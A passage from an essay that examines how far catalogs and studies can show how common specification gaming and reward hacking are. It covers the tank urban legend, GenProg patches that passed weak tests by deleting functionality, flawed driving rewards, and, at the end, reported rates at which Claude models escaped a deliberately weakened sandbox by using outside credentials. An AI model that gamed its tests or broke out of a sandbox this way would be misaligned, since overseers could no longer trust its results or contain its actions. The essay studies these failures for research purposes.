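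These listeners had heard every name on the list, whereas someone who reads a catalog of specification gaming sees only the cases of gaming and none of the runs in which the agent did what its designer wanted. Tversky and Kahneman describe a similar problem with an imaginary clinician who wonders whether a depressed patient will attempt suicide. The clinician easily remembers earlier patients who did, because those cases were dramatic, and forgets the much larger number of depressed patients who did not. The number of suicide attempts the clinician can remember is therefore little help in estimating this patient's risk.

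People may also overestimate whatever they hear about most. *Availability*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, describes a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues in which people thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, although disease killed about sixteen times as many. They also thought murder was more common than suicide, when suicide was twice as common. The essay suggests this is because people talk about murders more.

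Tversky and Kahneman recruited the listeners for the experiment with names through a student newspaper, but they know of no reason to think that the intuitive predictions of research psychologists or stockbrokers are less prone to such biases. AI researchers might still do better when judging their own field. Estimates of how common specification gaming is also depend on who makes them. According to Lehman and colleagues, experienced researchers in digital evolution know that such surprises happen all the time, even though the literature rarely mentions them. Outsiders may therefore underestimate how common gaming is if they read only research papers, or overestimate it if they read only the lists.

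### The neural network and the tanks

If people repeat stories because they are memorable and useful, a good enough story should spread whether or not it is true. A story about a neural network and tanks seems to have spread this way. In the usual version, the US Army trained a network to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. The network did this perfectly, even on photographs the researchers had held back from training, but failed on a new set. Someone then noticed that all the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and all those without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather.

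Branwen looked for the original experiment and found more than twenty versions of the story but no primary source. The versions differ in almost every detail. The tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood, and the date ranges from the early days of neural networks to the Gulf War. The tanks are in the sun in Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's 1992 article, one of the earliest printed versions, and under cloud in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 version. Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, blamed the way the film had been developed. In a 2002 lecture, robot tanks shoot at nothing on sunny days and at everything on hazy ones.

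The most likely source of the tank story is a question at a conference. In a 2013 email to Yudkowsky, the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about fifty years earlier, where someone presented a network that could detect tanks. Fredkin suggested that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He didn't claim that anyone had confirmed this.

Branwen thinks the speaker was probably presenting the work of Laveen Kanal and his colleagues at Philco-Ford, who built a system to recognize tanks in aerial photographs in the early 1960s. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports, which would have made a rumour hard to answer. The group's image processing also removed differences in overall brightness, so their system may not have been able to make the mistake. On this account, people came to repeat Fredkin's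 question as fact, and then added the failed test and the weather.

The link between Fredkin's question and Kanal's system is a reasonable guess. Jeff Kaufman, who also searched for the story's origin in *Detecting Tanks*, considered a well-known collection of tank images but ruled it out because the Dreyfus version was already in print in 1992. O'Connor (2022) found in declassified CIA documents that American intelligence spent 1963 to 1966 secretly developing an early neural network, the Perceptron, to help people interpret photographs. This doesn't support the tank story, but it shows that similar work from that period could stay hidden for decades. That weakens Branwen's argument that if some other military project were the source, reports or spin-offs from it should have surfaced by now. It is safer to conclude that nobody has produced evidence for the story than that it certainly never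 happened.

People kept telling the story despite doubts about it. The Dreyfus article calls it a "legend", but Hubert Dreyfus dropped the word when he retold the story in a book the same year. Neil Fraser, who published a version in 1998, wrote that it might be apocryphal but that this "doesn't really matter", because it illustrates the problem so well.

A story can also change quickly. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier that used snow to tell wolves from dogs, to test whether people would spot the flaw. By the following year, a writer had described it as a network that accidentally learned the wrong thing.

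The problem described in the tank story does happen. Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, had assistants photograph insects of 54 classes in alcohol, one class at a time. Different bubbles formed on different days, and the classifier learned to identify the bubbles instead of the insects. Branwen would rather people told true stories like this one, and also distinguishes such cases from misspecified rewards. Better photographs would have fixed Dietterich's classifier, but more data cannot fix a reward for the wrong thing.

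Branwen's own list of alternative examples shows how hard it is to keep doubtful stories out. One entry, sourced only to a username, describes a planning program for a NASA mission to Mars that got the most out of its supplies by killing two thirds of the crew.

False stories add to the count of cases, so repeating them can partly offset the real failures that go unreported. The size of this effect is unclear, because the number of unreported failures is unknown and few stories have been investigated as thoroughly as the tank story. A catalog may also keep a case after someone has debunked it. The AI Incident Database lists Branwen's essay, *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, as a report on Incident 29, "Image Classification of Battle Tanks", so anyone who counts the database's incidents without reading the reports will include the tank story.

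## What a list of cases can and cannot show

Even if every case in a catalog were true, appeared only once and fitted the definition of specification gaming, the length of the catalog would depend on more than how common gaming is. The expected number of entries is

C = N × p × r

where N is the number of runs in the field, p is the prevalence of gaming in those runs, and r is the chance that someone notices a case, reports it and chooses it for the catalog. Readers usually know only C.

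In two invented fields, r = 0.03, so 3 in every 100 cases of gaming reach a list. Researchers in the first field carry out a million runs, and 0.1% of them involve gaming. Researchers in the second carry out ten thousand runs, and 10% of them involve gaming. Each field has 1,000 cases and a list of about 30, so nobody could tell from the lists that gaming is a hundred times as common in the second field.

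Knowing the number of runs isn't enough to work out the prevalence either. A list of 30 cases from a million runs fits a prevalence of 0.1% if 3% of cases reach the list, but also one of 10% if only 0.03% do. Since r can't be more than 1, C and N alone show only that p is at least C/N, which is 0.003% in the first field and 0.3% in the second. The true prevalence in both fields is about 33 times this limit.

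The chance that a case gets listed can also change with the number of cases. If Lehman and colleagues had received 900 submissions instead of 90, they might still have published about 32 anecdotes, because a paper has limited space. The number of submissions is therefore more informative than the number of published anecdotes, though it also depends on how many people read the call for submissions. People may also stop reporting an exploit once it is familiar, so a list could grow more slowly as gaming becomes more common.

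### When the length of a list is evidence

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. By Bayes' rule, a reader should multiply the odds they gave the first hypothesis beforehand by this ratio. If they thought the two equally probable and the ratio is 5, they should now think the first five times as probable as the second. A ratio of 1 should leave their opinion unchanged.

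Suppose the first hypothesis is that 10% of runs involve gaming, and the second is that 0.1% do. In a field with a million runs, if 3% of gaming cases reach the list (r = 0.03), the first predicts about 3,000 entries and the second about 30. Someone who hears only that the list has "at least 20 examples" has learned almost nothing about which hypothesis is right. If cases reach the list independently, a list that long is practically certain under the first hypothesis and about 98% probable under the second, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.02.

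If the same reader knows N and r and learns that the list has exactly 30 entries, that is overwhelming evidence for the low prevalence, because the high one predicts 3,000. In a small field, even a short list can be strong evidence for the high prevalence. With 1,000 runs and the same r, the high prevalence predicts three entries and the low one predicts 0.03. The chance of at least one entry is then about 95% under the high prevalence and 3% under the low one, so finding at least one favours the high prevalence by about 32 to 1.

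Nobody has these numbers for the real catalogs. For Krakovna's list, N would have to include decades of runs by evolutionary algorithms, reinforcement-learning agents and language models, most of which left no public record. If we knew only that N × r, the number of runs times the reporting rate, was between 300 and 300,000, a list of 30 cases would be consistent with any prevalence from 0.01% to 10%.

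The lists are evidence that gaming happens, since they would have no true entries if it never did. But we can learn little from them about how often it happens.

### Which arguments from the lists need a denominator

The best arguments for the lists don't depend on their length. A single verified case is enough to show that a program can surprise the person who wrote it, so this argument needs no denominator. Many people assume such surprises are impossible because a program only follows instructions. Lehman and colleagues reply that, for many programs, nobody can predict the outcome without running them, which is a well-known result in theoretical computer science. Their anecdotes, which come mostly from the people who ran the experiments, are practical examples of this.

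A list of cases can show that there are many ways to game an objective, even without a denominator. The lists include badly chosen formulas, flaws in physics simulators, a deleted answer file and organisms that detected when they were being tested. Counting the different verified mechanisms gives a minimum for how many exist, but it doesn't show how common each one is. If a list has ten simulator bugs and five bad formulas, simulator bugs may be twice as common, or people may be twice as likely to report them.

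Krakovna draws on this variety to argue that "just close this one" is not an adequate reply to fifty loopholes. This argument against treating each case as an isolated slip doesn't need a denominator. The designers of fifty different objectives all missed something, and their mistakes look obvious now partly because of hindsight. Lehman and colleagues make the same point about their anecdotes, noting that people tend to overestimate how predictable an event was once they know the outcome.

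But the fifty loopholes come from many different projects, so the list doesn't show that any one designer had to close fifty. A designer who closed a single loophole may have solved the problem for that project. With Peter Krcah's jumping creatures and William Punch's carbon atoms, a second exploit followed the repair of the first. Such cases are better evidence against the reply, because they show that one repair may not be enough. Estimating how many repairs a typical project needs would require a record of all projects, including those where the first repair worked and those that needed none.

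Inferring that surprise is common requires a denominator. Lehman and colleagues acknowledge that they offer "no formal proof" that digital evolution can generate surprise, but they think the diversity of their anecdotes highlights how common and widespread such surprise is in practice. Diversity is weak evidence of frequency, because rare events can also be diverse if there are enough runs. The 1,000 cases in the first invented field could all be different, even though 99.9% of the runs contained no gaming. Lehman and colleagues also suggest that evolutionary surprise "may indeed be a universal property of all complex evolving systems". Testing that would require choosing systems without knowing whether they had produced a surprise, then looking for any that had not.

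Their claim is more convincing if it is about researchers rather than runs. A researcher who carries out 10,000 runs in a career, with gaming in 0.1% of them, can expect ten cases. Nearly everyone in such a field would have seen gaming, so whether it counts as common or rare depends on whether the denominator is people or runs.

The contributors also know about their own uneventful runs, which the anecdotes leave out. Their judgement that such surprises are routine is therefore also evidence, and probably better than the 32 stories. But it relies on memory, so the availability heuristic could distort it.

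### Rare failures with high costs

Someone who relies on the lists might reply that the rate doesn't matter much if the failures are serious enough. The expected cost per run is the failure rate multiplied by the cost of each failure. A failure that happens once in a million runs and costs $100 million has an expected cost of $100 per run, while one that happens once in ten runs and costs $10 has an expected cost of $1.

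In an example from aviation, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an air traffic control instruction in December 1974, descended too early on the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board (Hooey, 2021, *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*). Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The United pilots told their company, but no system existed for passing the warning to other airlines. Their report was reason enough to warn other crews, even without knowing how often the mistake happened.

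The reply is right that a single case can justify action, especially when the repair is easy. But the United near miss happened on the same approach as the later crash, so its relevance was obvious. Most of the listed cases of specification gaming did little harm beyond wasted computer time and some embarrassment. Inferring a danger from a boat going in circles in a video game requires showing that the same kind of failure could occur where the stakes are high, and a longer list wouldn't show that. People dividing limited effort between several major risks also need at least a rough idea of how likely each one is.

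### What aviation does with voluntary reports

The crash led NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. The FAA pays for it and NASA runs it. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others send in confidential accounts of mistakes and close calls, about 100,000 a year according to Hooey. People who report within ten days get limited immunity from penalties. This gives them a reason to report, as co-authorship did for researchers in digital evolution.

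Two experts read each report and combine reports of the same event, which avoids some of the double counting found across the gaming catalogs. Fewer than a fifth of the submitted reports enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. Selection continues after a case is reported, as it does in the gaming catalogs.

In the memo accompanying *Cockpit Resource Management (CRM) Issues* (2008), a set of 50 reports on how flight crews work together, NASA warns that reports of a problem cannot be used to infer how common it is, because reporting is voluntary. For example, NASA receives several thousand reports each year of altitude deviations, in which an aircraft strays from its assigned height, but these might cover more than half of all such deviations or only a small fraction. Near collisions might also seem more concentrated in one area than another just because the pilots there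 are more willing to report them.

In the formula, r is unknown and differs from place to place, and N can also change. Hooey gives a total of 107,879 reports for 2019 and 65,656 for 2020. She attributes this 39% drop to the fall in flights during the COVID-19 pandemic, so it doesn't show that flying became 39% safer. Shostack + Friends Blog quotes a New York Times article that found near misses in the NASA database had more than doubled over a decade, but the newspaper could not determine whether safety had worsened or people were reporting more.

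NASA does claim that the reports give a minimum. In its hypothetical example, if it receives 881 reports of aircraft straying off course in a year, at least about 881 such events took place. This assumes the reports are accurate, and NASA says in *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify them. The tank story shows that a list of unverified cases may not give even a reliable minimum.

The FAA considers the reports very effective for identifying hazards but advises against using them to work out distributions or trends. Charlie Billings, who helped to design the system, thought its value lay in careful study of the narratives, not in "counting adverse events". In one of Hooey's examples, a crew noticed that an arrival chart gave an altitude of 2,000 feet when it should have been 3,000. After NASA passed this on, the publisher found it had missed the number in a revision and promised a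 corrected chart. In another, a pilot reported that the wings of an aircraft with add-on wingtips had oscillated in light turbulence. The FAA then found about 40 similar incidents and began a formal safety review. Someone designing a fitness function can use the gaming catalogs in the same way, by reading how other people's objectives failed and checking their own for the same flaws.

NASA also tried to measure rates by surveying pilots about safety events and hours flown. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) explains that valid conclusions about a whole population require probability sampling, in which chance determines who takes part, so a call for volunteers isn't enough. But the assessment also found implausible values for many types of event in the survey data, and a suspicious number of answers that ended in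 0 or 5. Lehman and colleagues' suggestion of surveying practitioners about surprise could also produce unreliable answers, because few people are likely to remember how many experiments they have run, let alone how many went as planned.

### Drug reports and the reporting odds ratio

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of harm that people suspect a medicine caused. Its database was long known as FAERS. The law firm Morgan Lewis reports in *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) that in March 2026 the agency launched a broader system called AEMS, which covers all the products it regulates.

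The FDA warns that FAERS reports cannot be used to calculate incidence, the rate at which new cases occur in a population. Reporters don't have to prove that the drug caused the event, many events go unreported, and a patient and the manufacturer may both report the same case. Publicity and the time a drug has been on the market also affect the number of reports. The FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview* repeats this warning for people who download the data.

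Researchers can still ask whether one kind of harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug. A common measure is the reporting odds ratio, which compares four counts. The numbers below are invented.

| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of other harms |
|---|---|---|
| New drug | a = 20 | b = 80 |
| All other drugs | c = 100 | d = 2,000 |

The reporting odds ratio is (a/b)/(c/d). The new drug has 20 reports of liver failure and 80 of other harms, a ratio of 0.25. All other drugs together have 100 and 2,000, a ratio of 0.05. The reporting odds ratio is 0.25/0.05 = 5, so the ratio of liver failure reports to reports of other harms is five times as high for the new drug as for all other drugs.

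Small counts can produce a high ratio by chance, so researchers also calculate a 95% confidence interval. The method in *Time to onset in statistical signal detection revisited* is to take the natural logarithm of the ratio, add and subtract 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d), and convert the results back. Here the interval runs from about 2.9 to 8.5. According to *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024), researchers often treat a combination as worth investigating if the lower end is above 1 and there are at least three reports.

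The ratio can be calculated without knowing how many patients took each drug. In C = N × p × r, N is the same for a and b because both come from the patients who took the new drug, so N cancels when a is divided by b. The chance of reporting also cancels if doctors are equally likely to report liver failure and other harms. If they report liver failure more readily, the ratio is unaffected as long as that preference is equally strong for every drug.

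A change in reporting does not cancel out if it affects only one cell of the table. Suppose a newspaper links the new drug to liver failure and doctors then report twice as many of these cases. The ratio rises from 5 to 10, although the drug is no more dangerous than before. The ratio also depends on reports of the drug's other harms. If there were only 20 of those instead of 80, the ratio would rise from the original 5 to 20 with the same number of liver failure reports.

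Cutroneo and colleagues therefore insist that the reporting odds ratio measures reporting, not risk. Other researchers have compared such measures with risks from controlled studies and found weak to moderate correlations. Cutroneo and colleagues also advise against using the ratio to compare the safety of two drugs, because that would require equal overall reporting rates and no differences in which harms people report.

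Researchers often ignore this advice. A review of 100 randomly chosen studies found that many overstated causal links or went too far in comparing drugs. The habit of drawing such conclusions from reports has a name, "pharmacovigilance syndrome". Readers of a funny list of AI failures can easily make the same mistake, since even specialists make it with official warnings in front of them.

Cutroneo and colleagues think reports of side effects work best for harms that are rare, serious and hard to explain without the drug, such as torsade de pointes, a dangerous heart rhythm. Heart disease and cancer are so common even without the drug that researchers learn more about them from healthcare databases, which also include patients who came to no harm. Something similar probably applies to specification gaming. A program that gets full marks by deleting the answers is hard to explain as an ordinary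 mistake, so one report is informative. A chatbot's false statement could easily be an ordinary mistake, so researchers would need to compare it with other runs to show that it results from gaming.

The reporting odds ratio could compare different kinds of gaming within the lists, but not gaming with other failures, because the lists contain only gaming. For example, someone could use it to ask whether evolutionary algorithms exploit software bugs more often, relative to their other exploits, than reinforcement learning does. The later copy of Krakovna's list has 26 evolutionary cases and 29 reinforcement-learning cases. Suppose, for illustration, that 13 of the evolutionary cases and 10 of the reinforcement-learning cases were bug exploits. The ratio would be (13/13)/(10/19) = 1.9.

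Concluding that the optimizers really differ in this way requires two assumptions. The first is that any preference for bug stories was equally strong in both fields, which is doubtful because half of the evolutionary cases come from the "greatest hits" that Lehman and colleagues selected. The second is that contributors in both fields divided their experiments into entries in the same way, which is also doubtful because OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment has four exploits in one entry. Even if both assumptions held, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.6 to 5.6, so the list would be too short to show which kind of optimizer favoured bugs.

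## Counted cases in evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning

Some researchers in evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning have examined every case in a defined set, including the unremarkable ones. In evolutionary computation, the most detailed counts come from automated program repair, which uses software to fix bugs in other software. In reinforcement learning, researchers have counted flawed rewards rather than the agents that exploit them. The main studies date from 2015 to 2023, so they describe older systems.

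### The tests that GenProg had to pass

GenProg is the program-repair system that got full marks when one of its candidates deleted the correct answers. It starts with a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails. As Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) explain in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, GenProg makes random patches by deleting code or copying in code from elsewhere in the same program. It concentrates on the parts that run during the failed tests. Patches that pass more tests are more likely to survive into the next round, where GenProg combines and mutates them. It stops when a patch passes every test or time runs out.

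The literal objective is to pass the tests, while the intended one is to repair the program. Lehman and colleagues describe two more cases in which these differed. MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, so GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. In another project, the fitness function limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none.

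According to Lehman and colleagues, GenProg is often successful, and in all three cases the researchers eventually got properly repaired programs by changing the fitness function or banning certain behaviour. But these three cases can't show how many of GenProg's other repairs were sound.

### An audit of the reported repairs

In 2012, GenProg's developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large programs such as PHP and Python. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked this claim in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. They downloaded and applied the patches, ran the patched programs on the original test inputs, and compared the outputs with the correct ones. They did the same for two related systems: RSRepair, which searches at random, and AE, which has no random element.

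A patch counts as plausible if the patched program gives the correct output for every test input, and as correct if it really fixes the bug.

| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs attempted | 105 | 24 | 105 |
| Bugs reported as fixed | 55 | 24 | 54 |
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Plausible patches | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Plausible patches that only remove functionality | 104 | 37 | 22 |
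| Correct patches | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Bugs with a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Only 5 of GenProg's 414 patches (1.2%) were correct, and they fixed 2 bugs instead of 55. Thirty-six of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes that developers had made to what a program does. RSRepair's 24 bugs all came from the 55 that GenProg had supposedly fixed, so its results aren't directly comparable with the others.

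The other 304 GenProg patches failed the tests that they had supposedly passed. Qi and colleagues trace this to test scripts that didn't check the program's output. For libtiff, an image-handling library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only the exit code, a number that a program returns when it finishes. Zero normally means no error, so a patched program could pass by returning zero even if it produced the wrong image. Of the 155 libtiff patches that GenProg accepted, 137 were not even plausible.

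For PHP, the script that ran the tests was itself written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched version of PHP, so a patch could break the script meant to test it. GenProg also checked only a part of the exit code that stays zero when a program crashes, so a patch could pass by making PHP crash.

Most of the plausible patches were also wrong, because the tests covered too little. Often only one test used the faulty feature and none checked that it did its job, so a patch could pass by removing the feature. For example, libtiff had a badly written check for integer overflow, which happens when a number is too large for the space reserved for it. The patches removed the check, which brought back an old security hole that let a remote attacker run code on the machine.

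Removing code can be the right fix, though. According to *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016), every correct patch from the three systems also amounted to a single deletion, so the number of deletions is not a count of gaming.

### Which of the wrong patches were gaming

GenProg accepted all 414 of these patches, so the 409 incorrect ones passed whatever check it used without fixing the bug. All 409 count under the broad definition of specification gaming, whereas an incorrect patch that failed its tests would be only a failed repair. Someone who takes the properly run tests as the objective would count only the 105 patches that were plausible but incorrect, and attribute the other 304 to broken equipment. But the catalogs include exploits of broken equipment, such as bugs in physics simulators, so leaving out the 304 would make the audit harder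 to compare with them.

The choice matters just as much if the unit is a bug. GenProg produced plausible patches, all of them incorrect, for 16 of the 105 bugs, or 15%. If patches that passed only because the checks were faulty also count, the figure is 53 bugs, or 50%.

Both figures depend on which edits GenProg can make, so they don't measure a tendency of evolution to exploit tests. GenProg can only delete code or copy code already in the program, and most of these bugs may have no correct repair of that kind. If a bug has none, any GenProg patch that passes the tests must be wrong. Qi and colleagues compare GenProg with SPR, which allows a wider range of edits. That range includes correct patches for 20 of the bugs, but GenProg could have produced only 3 of those patches.

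Qi and colleagues also repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed the known bad patches, and reran GenProg wherever it had produced an incorrect patch. GenProg found 13 new patches for two bugs, all incorrect. After they added two more tests, it found none. The better tests stopped the gaming but didn't lead to any repairs, unlike in the stories Lehman and colleagues tell. Both accounts could be right, since they concern different programs.

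Evolution may have contributed little to these results. Most of the programs failed only one test, so a patch either made the program pass that test or scored no better than the original, which left evolution no partial progress to select. Random search did about as badly. Kali, a system Qi and colleagues wrote that can only remove functionality, found plausible patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for 3. The audit is therefore good evidence that weak tests let wrong patches through, whatever kind of search produces them.

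Two of the auditors, Fan Long and Martin Rinard, had developed SPR, so they had an interest in GenProg doing badly. But GenProg's developers had chosen the 105 bugs, and the auditors published a test exposing the fault in each incorrect patch, so others can check the verdicts. In the abstract of a 2025 talk, Long recalls that the paper was originally meant to introduce a new repair algorithm and became a study of correctness because of reviewers' comments. Lehman and colleagues blame reviewers for keeping failures out of print, but in this case reviewers helped get hundreds of them published.

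Until then, the gamed repairs had counted as successes. Other researchers cited the 55 fixed bugs as a reason to use GenProg or as a benchmark for new systems. *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) notes that before the work of Smith and colleagues, researchers in the field counted the patches that passed the tests and seldom judged a system by whether its patches were correct.

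Similar results followed for other programs and methods. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) tested new Java versions of GenProg and Kali, along with a third system, on 224 bugs. Qi and colleagues report that only 8 of the 42 plausible patches examined in that study were undoubtedly correct. Some of the other 34 may also have been correct, and only one analyst judged each patch. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) used the same 224 bugs to study whether automatically generated tests would help. The extra tests could change the patches but weren't effective at turning incorrect ones into correct ones. In 2018 Lo, Le Goues and their coauthors found that patches also overfit their tests when a system derives them by logical analysis of the code instead of trial and error.

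### Patches that fail on new tests

The 414 patches in the audit all came from runs that GenProg counted as successful, so they can't show how often a run ends in gaming. Smith and colleagues also recorded the unsuccessful runs. They collected 998 faulty versions of six short programs, written by students in an introductory course at the University of California, Davis. The instructor's solutions were 13 to 24 lines long.

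Each program had two sets of tests. The instructor wrote one from the assignment description, and the researchers generated the other from the instructor's solution, mostly with software. This let them build a patch with one set and check it with the other. A patch overfits if it passes all the tests used to build it but fails some of the held-out tests.

For the main experiment, Smith and colleagues took the 778 versions that passed some of the instructor's tests and failed others. They ran GenProg 20 times on each version with a quarter of these tests, and 20 times each with half, three quarters and all of them. It found a patch in 16,104 of the 62,240 runs, or 25.9%. The median patch passed 75.0% of the held-out tests. RSRepair, which they call TrpAutoRepair, found patches in 31.1% of its runs, with the same median.

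Smith and colleagues report the share of held-out tests that the patches passed, not the share of patches that overfit. The median was 75%, so at least half of the patches failed some held-out test. If the median covers the patches from all the runs, at least 13% of GenProg's runs ended with a patch that overfit. The rate per run is much lower than the rate per patch because most runs found no patch.

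One example shows how a patch can overfit. A student's function for finding the median of three numbers failed one of six generated tests. GenProg used those tests to repair it, and one of its patches returned the third number whenever the second was smaller than the first. Only one test met that condition, and its inputs were 2, 0 and 1, whose median is the third number. The patched function passed all six tests, but for 6, 2 and 8 it returns 8 instead of 6. It passed only five of the instructor's seven tests, one fewer than the student's version.

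With a different random seed, GenProg produced a patch that returns the correct median of any three numbers. Smith and colleagues criticize the patch for keeping the student's checks for equal numbers, but these are harmless, because if two of the three numbers are equal, that value is the median. GenProg can therefore produce either a gamed patch or a sound one with the same tests.

A patch can fail held-out tests without gaming. If a program has two faults, a patch that properly repairs one will still fail tests for the other. Comparing the program before and after the patch helps to separate such cases from gaming. When a program already passed most of its tests, both systems were more likely to lower its score on the held-out tests than to raise it. The patches that lowered the score introduced new faults, so leftover faults can't explain all the failures.

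The students' own repairs also overfit. Students could see how many of the instructor's tests their program passed, but not the tests themselves, and many of their final versions failed on the held-out tests. The difference between the students and the two systems was not statistically significant. The students were beginners writing very short programs, so the comparison may not hold for professional software. But it shows why a rate of overfitting needs a human baseline, without which a reader might blame the optimizer for mistakes people make just as often with the same tests.

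The choice of tests also made a large difference. Patches did better on the held-out tests when GenProg had more of the instructor's tests to work with. GenProg overfit much more when it used the generated tests and its patches were checked against the instructor's tests. Trimming the patches to their essential changes made no difference.

### Flawed rewards in research on self-driving cars

A flawed reward makes gaming possible but does not guarantee it. Suppose a few seconds of high speed give a driving agent enough reward to offset the penalty for a crash. The flaw exists even if the agent never learns to drive fast enough to exploit it.

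In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight simple checks for errors in reward functions and applied them to published research on reinforcement learning for driving, concentrating on ten papers. They report "near-universal flaws". Only one of the ten papers specified its problem thoroughly, so readers would struggle to check the others for such flaws themselves.

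Knox and colleagues examined published reward functions for one application and found flaws in almost all of them. This is evidence that opportunities for gaming are common in the field, but they did not count how many agents exploited those opportunities. They suspect that rewards for other tasks have similar flaws.

How researchers design rewards may explain why flaws survive. All eight groups of authors who described their process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error. A designer who works this way trains an agent, watches what it does, and changes the reward if the behaviour is bad. This removes the flaws that one agent exploited, but an agent with more training or a better algorithm may exploit others. A published reward can therefore be flawed even if the agent trained on it drives well.

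*The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth et al., 2023), which shares three authors with the driving study, examines this practice. Its subtitle names overfitting as one of the dangers. A reward adjusted until one learning algorithm behaves well may fail with another, just as a program-repair patch may fail on new tests.

Researchers can also check a reward function without waiting for an agent to exploit it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric for how well the preferences implied by a reward function match those of a person with a stake in the outcome. The paper warns that the result may mislead if people's stated preferences differ from their real ones. Any count of flawed rewards would have the same problem, because someone has to say what the reward was supposed to achieve.

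### Nine rewards with deliberate flaws

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* that reward hacking had been "widely observed, but not yet systematically studied". They deliberately built flawed rewards to see what agents would do. For each, they wrote both the true reward and the flawed proxy as formulas, so they could train agents on the proxy and score them on the true reward.

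They used simulations of highway traffic, the response to COVID, and insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game *Riverraid*. They made the agents more capable mainly by making the neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger. The table shows whether the true reward fell.

| Simulation | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No |
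| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes, sharply |
| Traffic | Rewards speed instead of short commutes | Yes, sharply |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes, sharply |
| COVID | Penalizes harm to health too little | No |
| COVID | Ignores political cost | Yes, sharply |
| *Riverraid* | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No |
| *Riverraid* | Adds a penalty for shooting | No |
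| Insulin | Ignores the cost of treatment | Yes |

The true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. In four of those cases, behaviour changed suddenly once the network reached a certain size. When the proxy rewarded average speed, for example, agents with small networks let their cars merge onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp. Average speed rose because most of the cars were already on the highway and no longer had to make room, but the average commute got much longer because some people were stuck on the ramp.

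All nine proxy rewards had a flaw, but four of them caused no fall in the true reward. A count of flawed rewards would have included all nine. In one version of *Riverraid*, for example, the proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and the true reward was the game score. Agents with larger networks flew better, so they survived longer and also scored more points by passing checkpoints.

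Even under this proxy, some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level while the simulation ran on, so it survived without shooting. The entry for this proxy in the table is still "No" because the true reward didn't fall as the networks grew. Counting every proxy under which some agent gamed its reward would raise the total to six.

The *Riverraid* proxy that gives smooth movement too little weight is also debatable. Pan and colleagues report that training an agent for longer on what seems to be the same proxy eventually lowered the true reward. Counting this case too would bring the total to seven, so the answer could be five, six or seven out of nine, even though the researchers had introduced every flaw themselves and knew the true reward exactly.

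These figures don't measure the share of flawed rewards that lead to gaming in general, because Pan and colleagues designed the nine proxies rather than drawing them at random from real projects. Combining their result with that of Knox and colleagues also doesn't show that agents game about half of all driving rewards, because the flaws Knox and colleagues found may be easier or harder to exploit than the planted ones.

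### Asking the researchers

Lehman and colleagues proposed a survey of how often researchers in digital evolution experience surprise, so a survey of gaming would need separate questions about exploits. They point out that their survey would rely on self-reports. Going beyond self-reports, for example by measuring physiological signals while researchers run their experiments, would probably be expensive.

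A survey would also miss any gaming that nobody had noticed. Before the audit, a researcher who believed GenProg had fixed 55 bugs would have had nothing surprising to report. Checking the results of a random sample of projects could uncover such cases, but it would take far more work than a survey.

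## Rates published by companies that build coding agents

Companies that build coding agents can look for gaming more easily than someone who surveys researchers or audits old projects, because they can keep a transcript of each run and have a language model search the transcripts. Some publish what they find, often in the system card for a new model. Unlike the catalogs, these reports usually give a denominator. But the companies choose the tasks, define what counts as a case and decide which results to publish.

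### Escapes from a weakened sandbox

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 with test results for several Claude models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the company ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened. In most of them, escaping was the only way to solve the task. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios. The rate was 3.3% for Opus 5.5, 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

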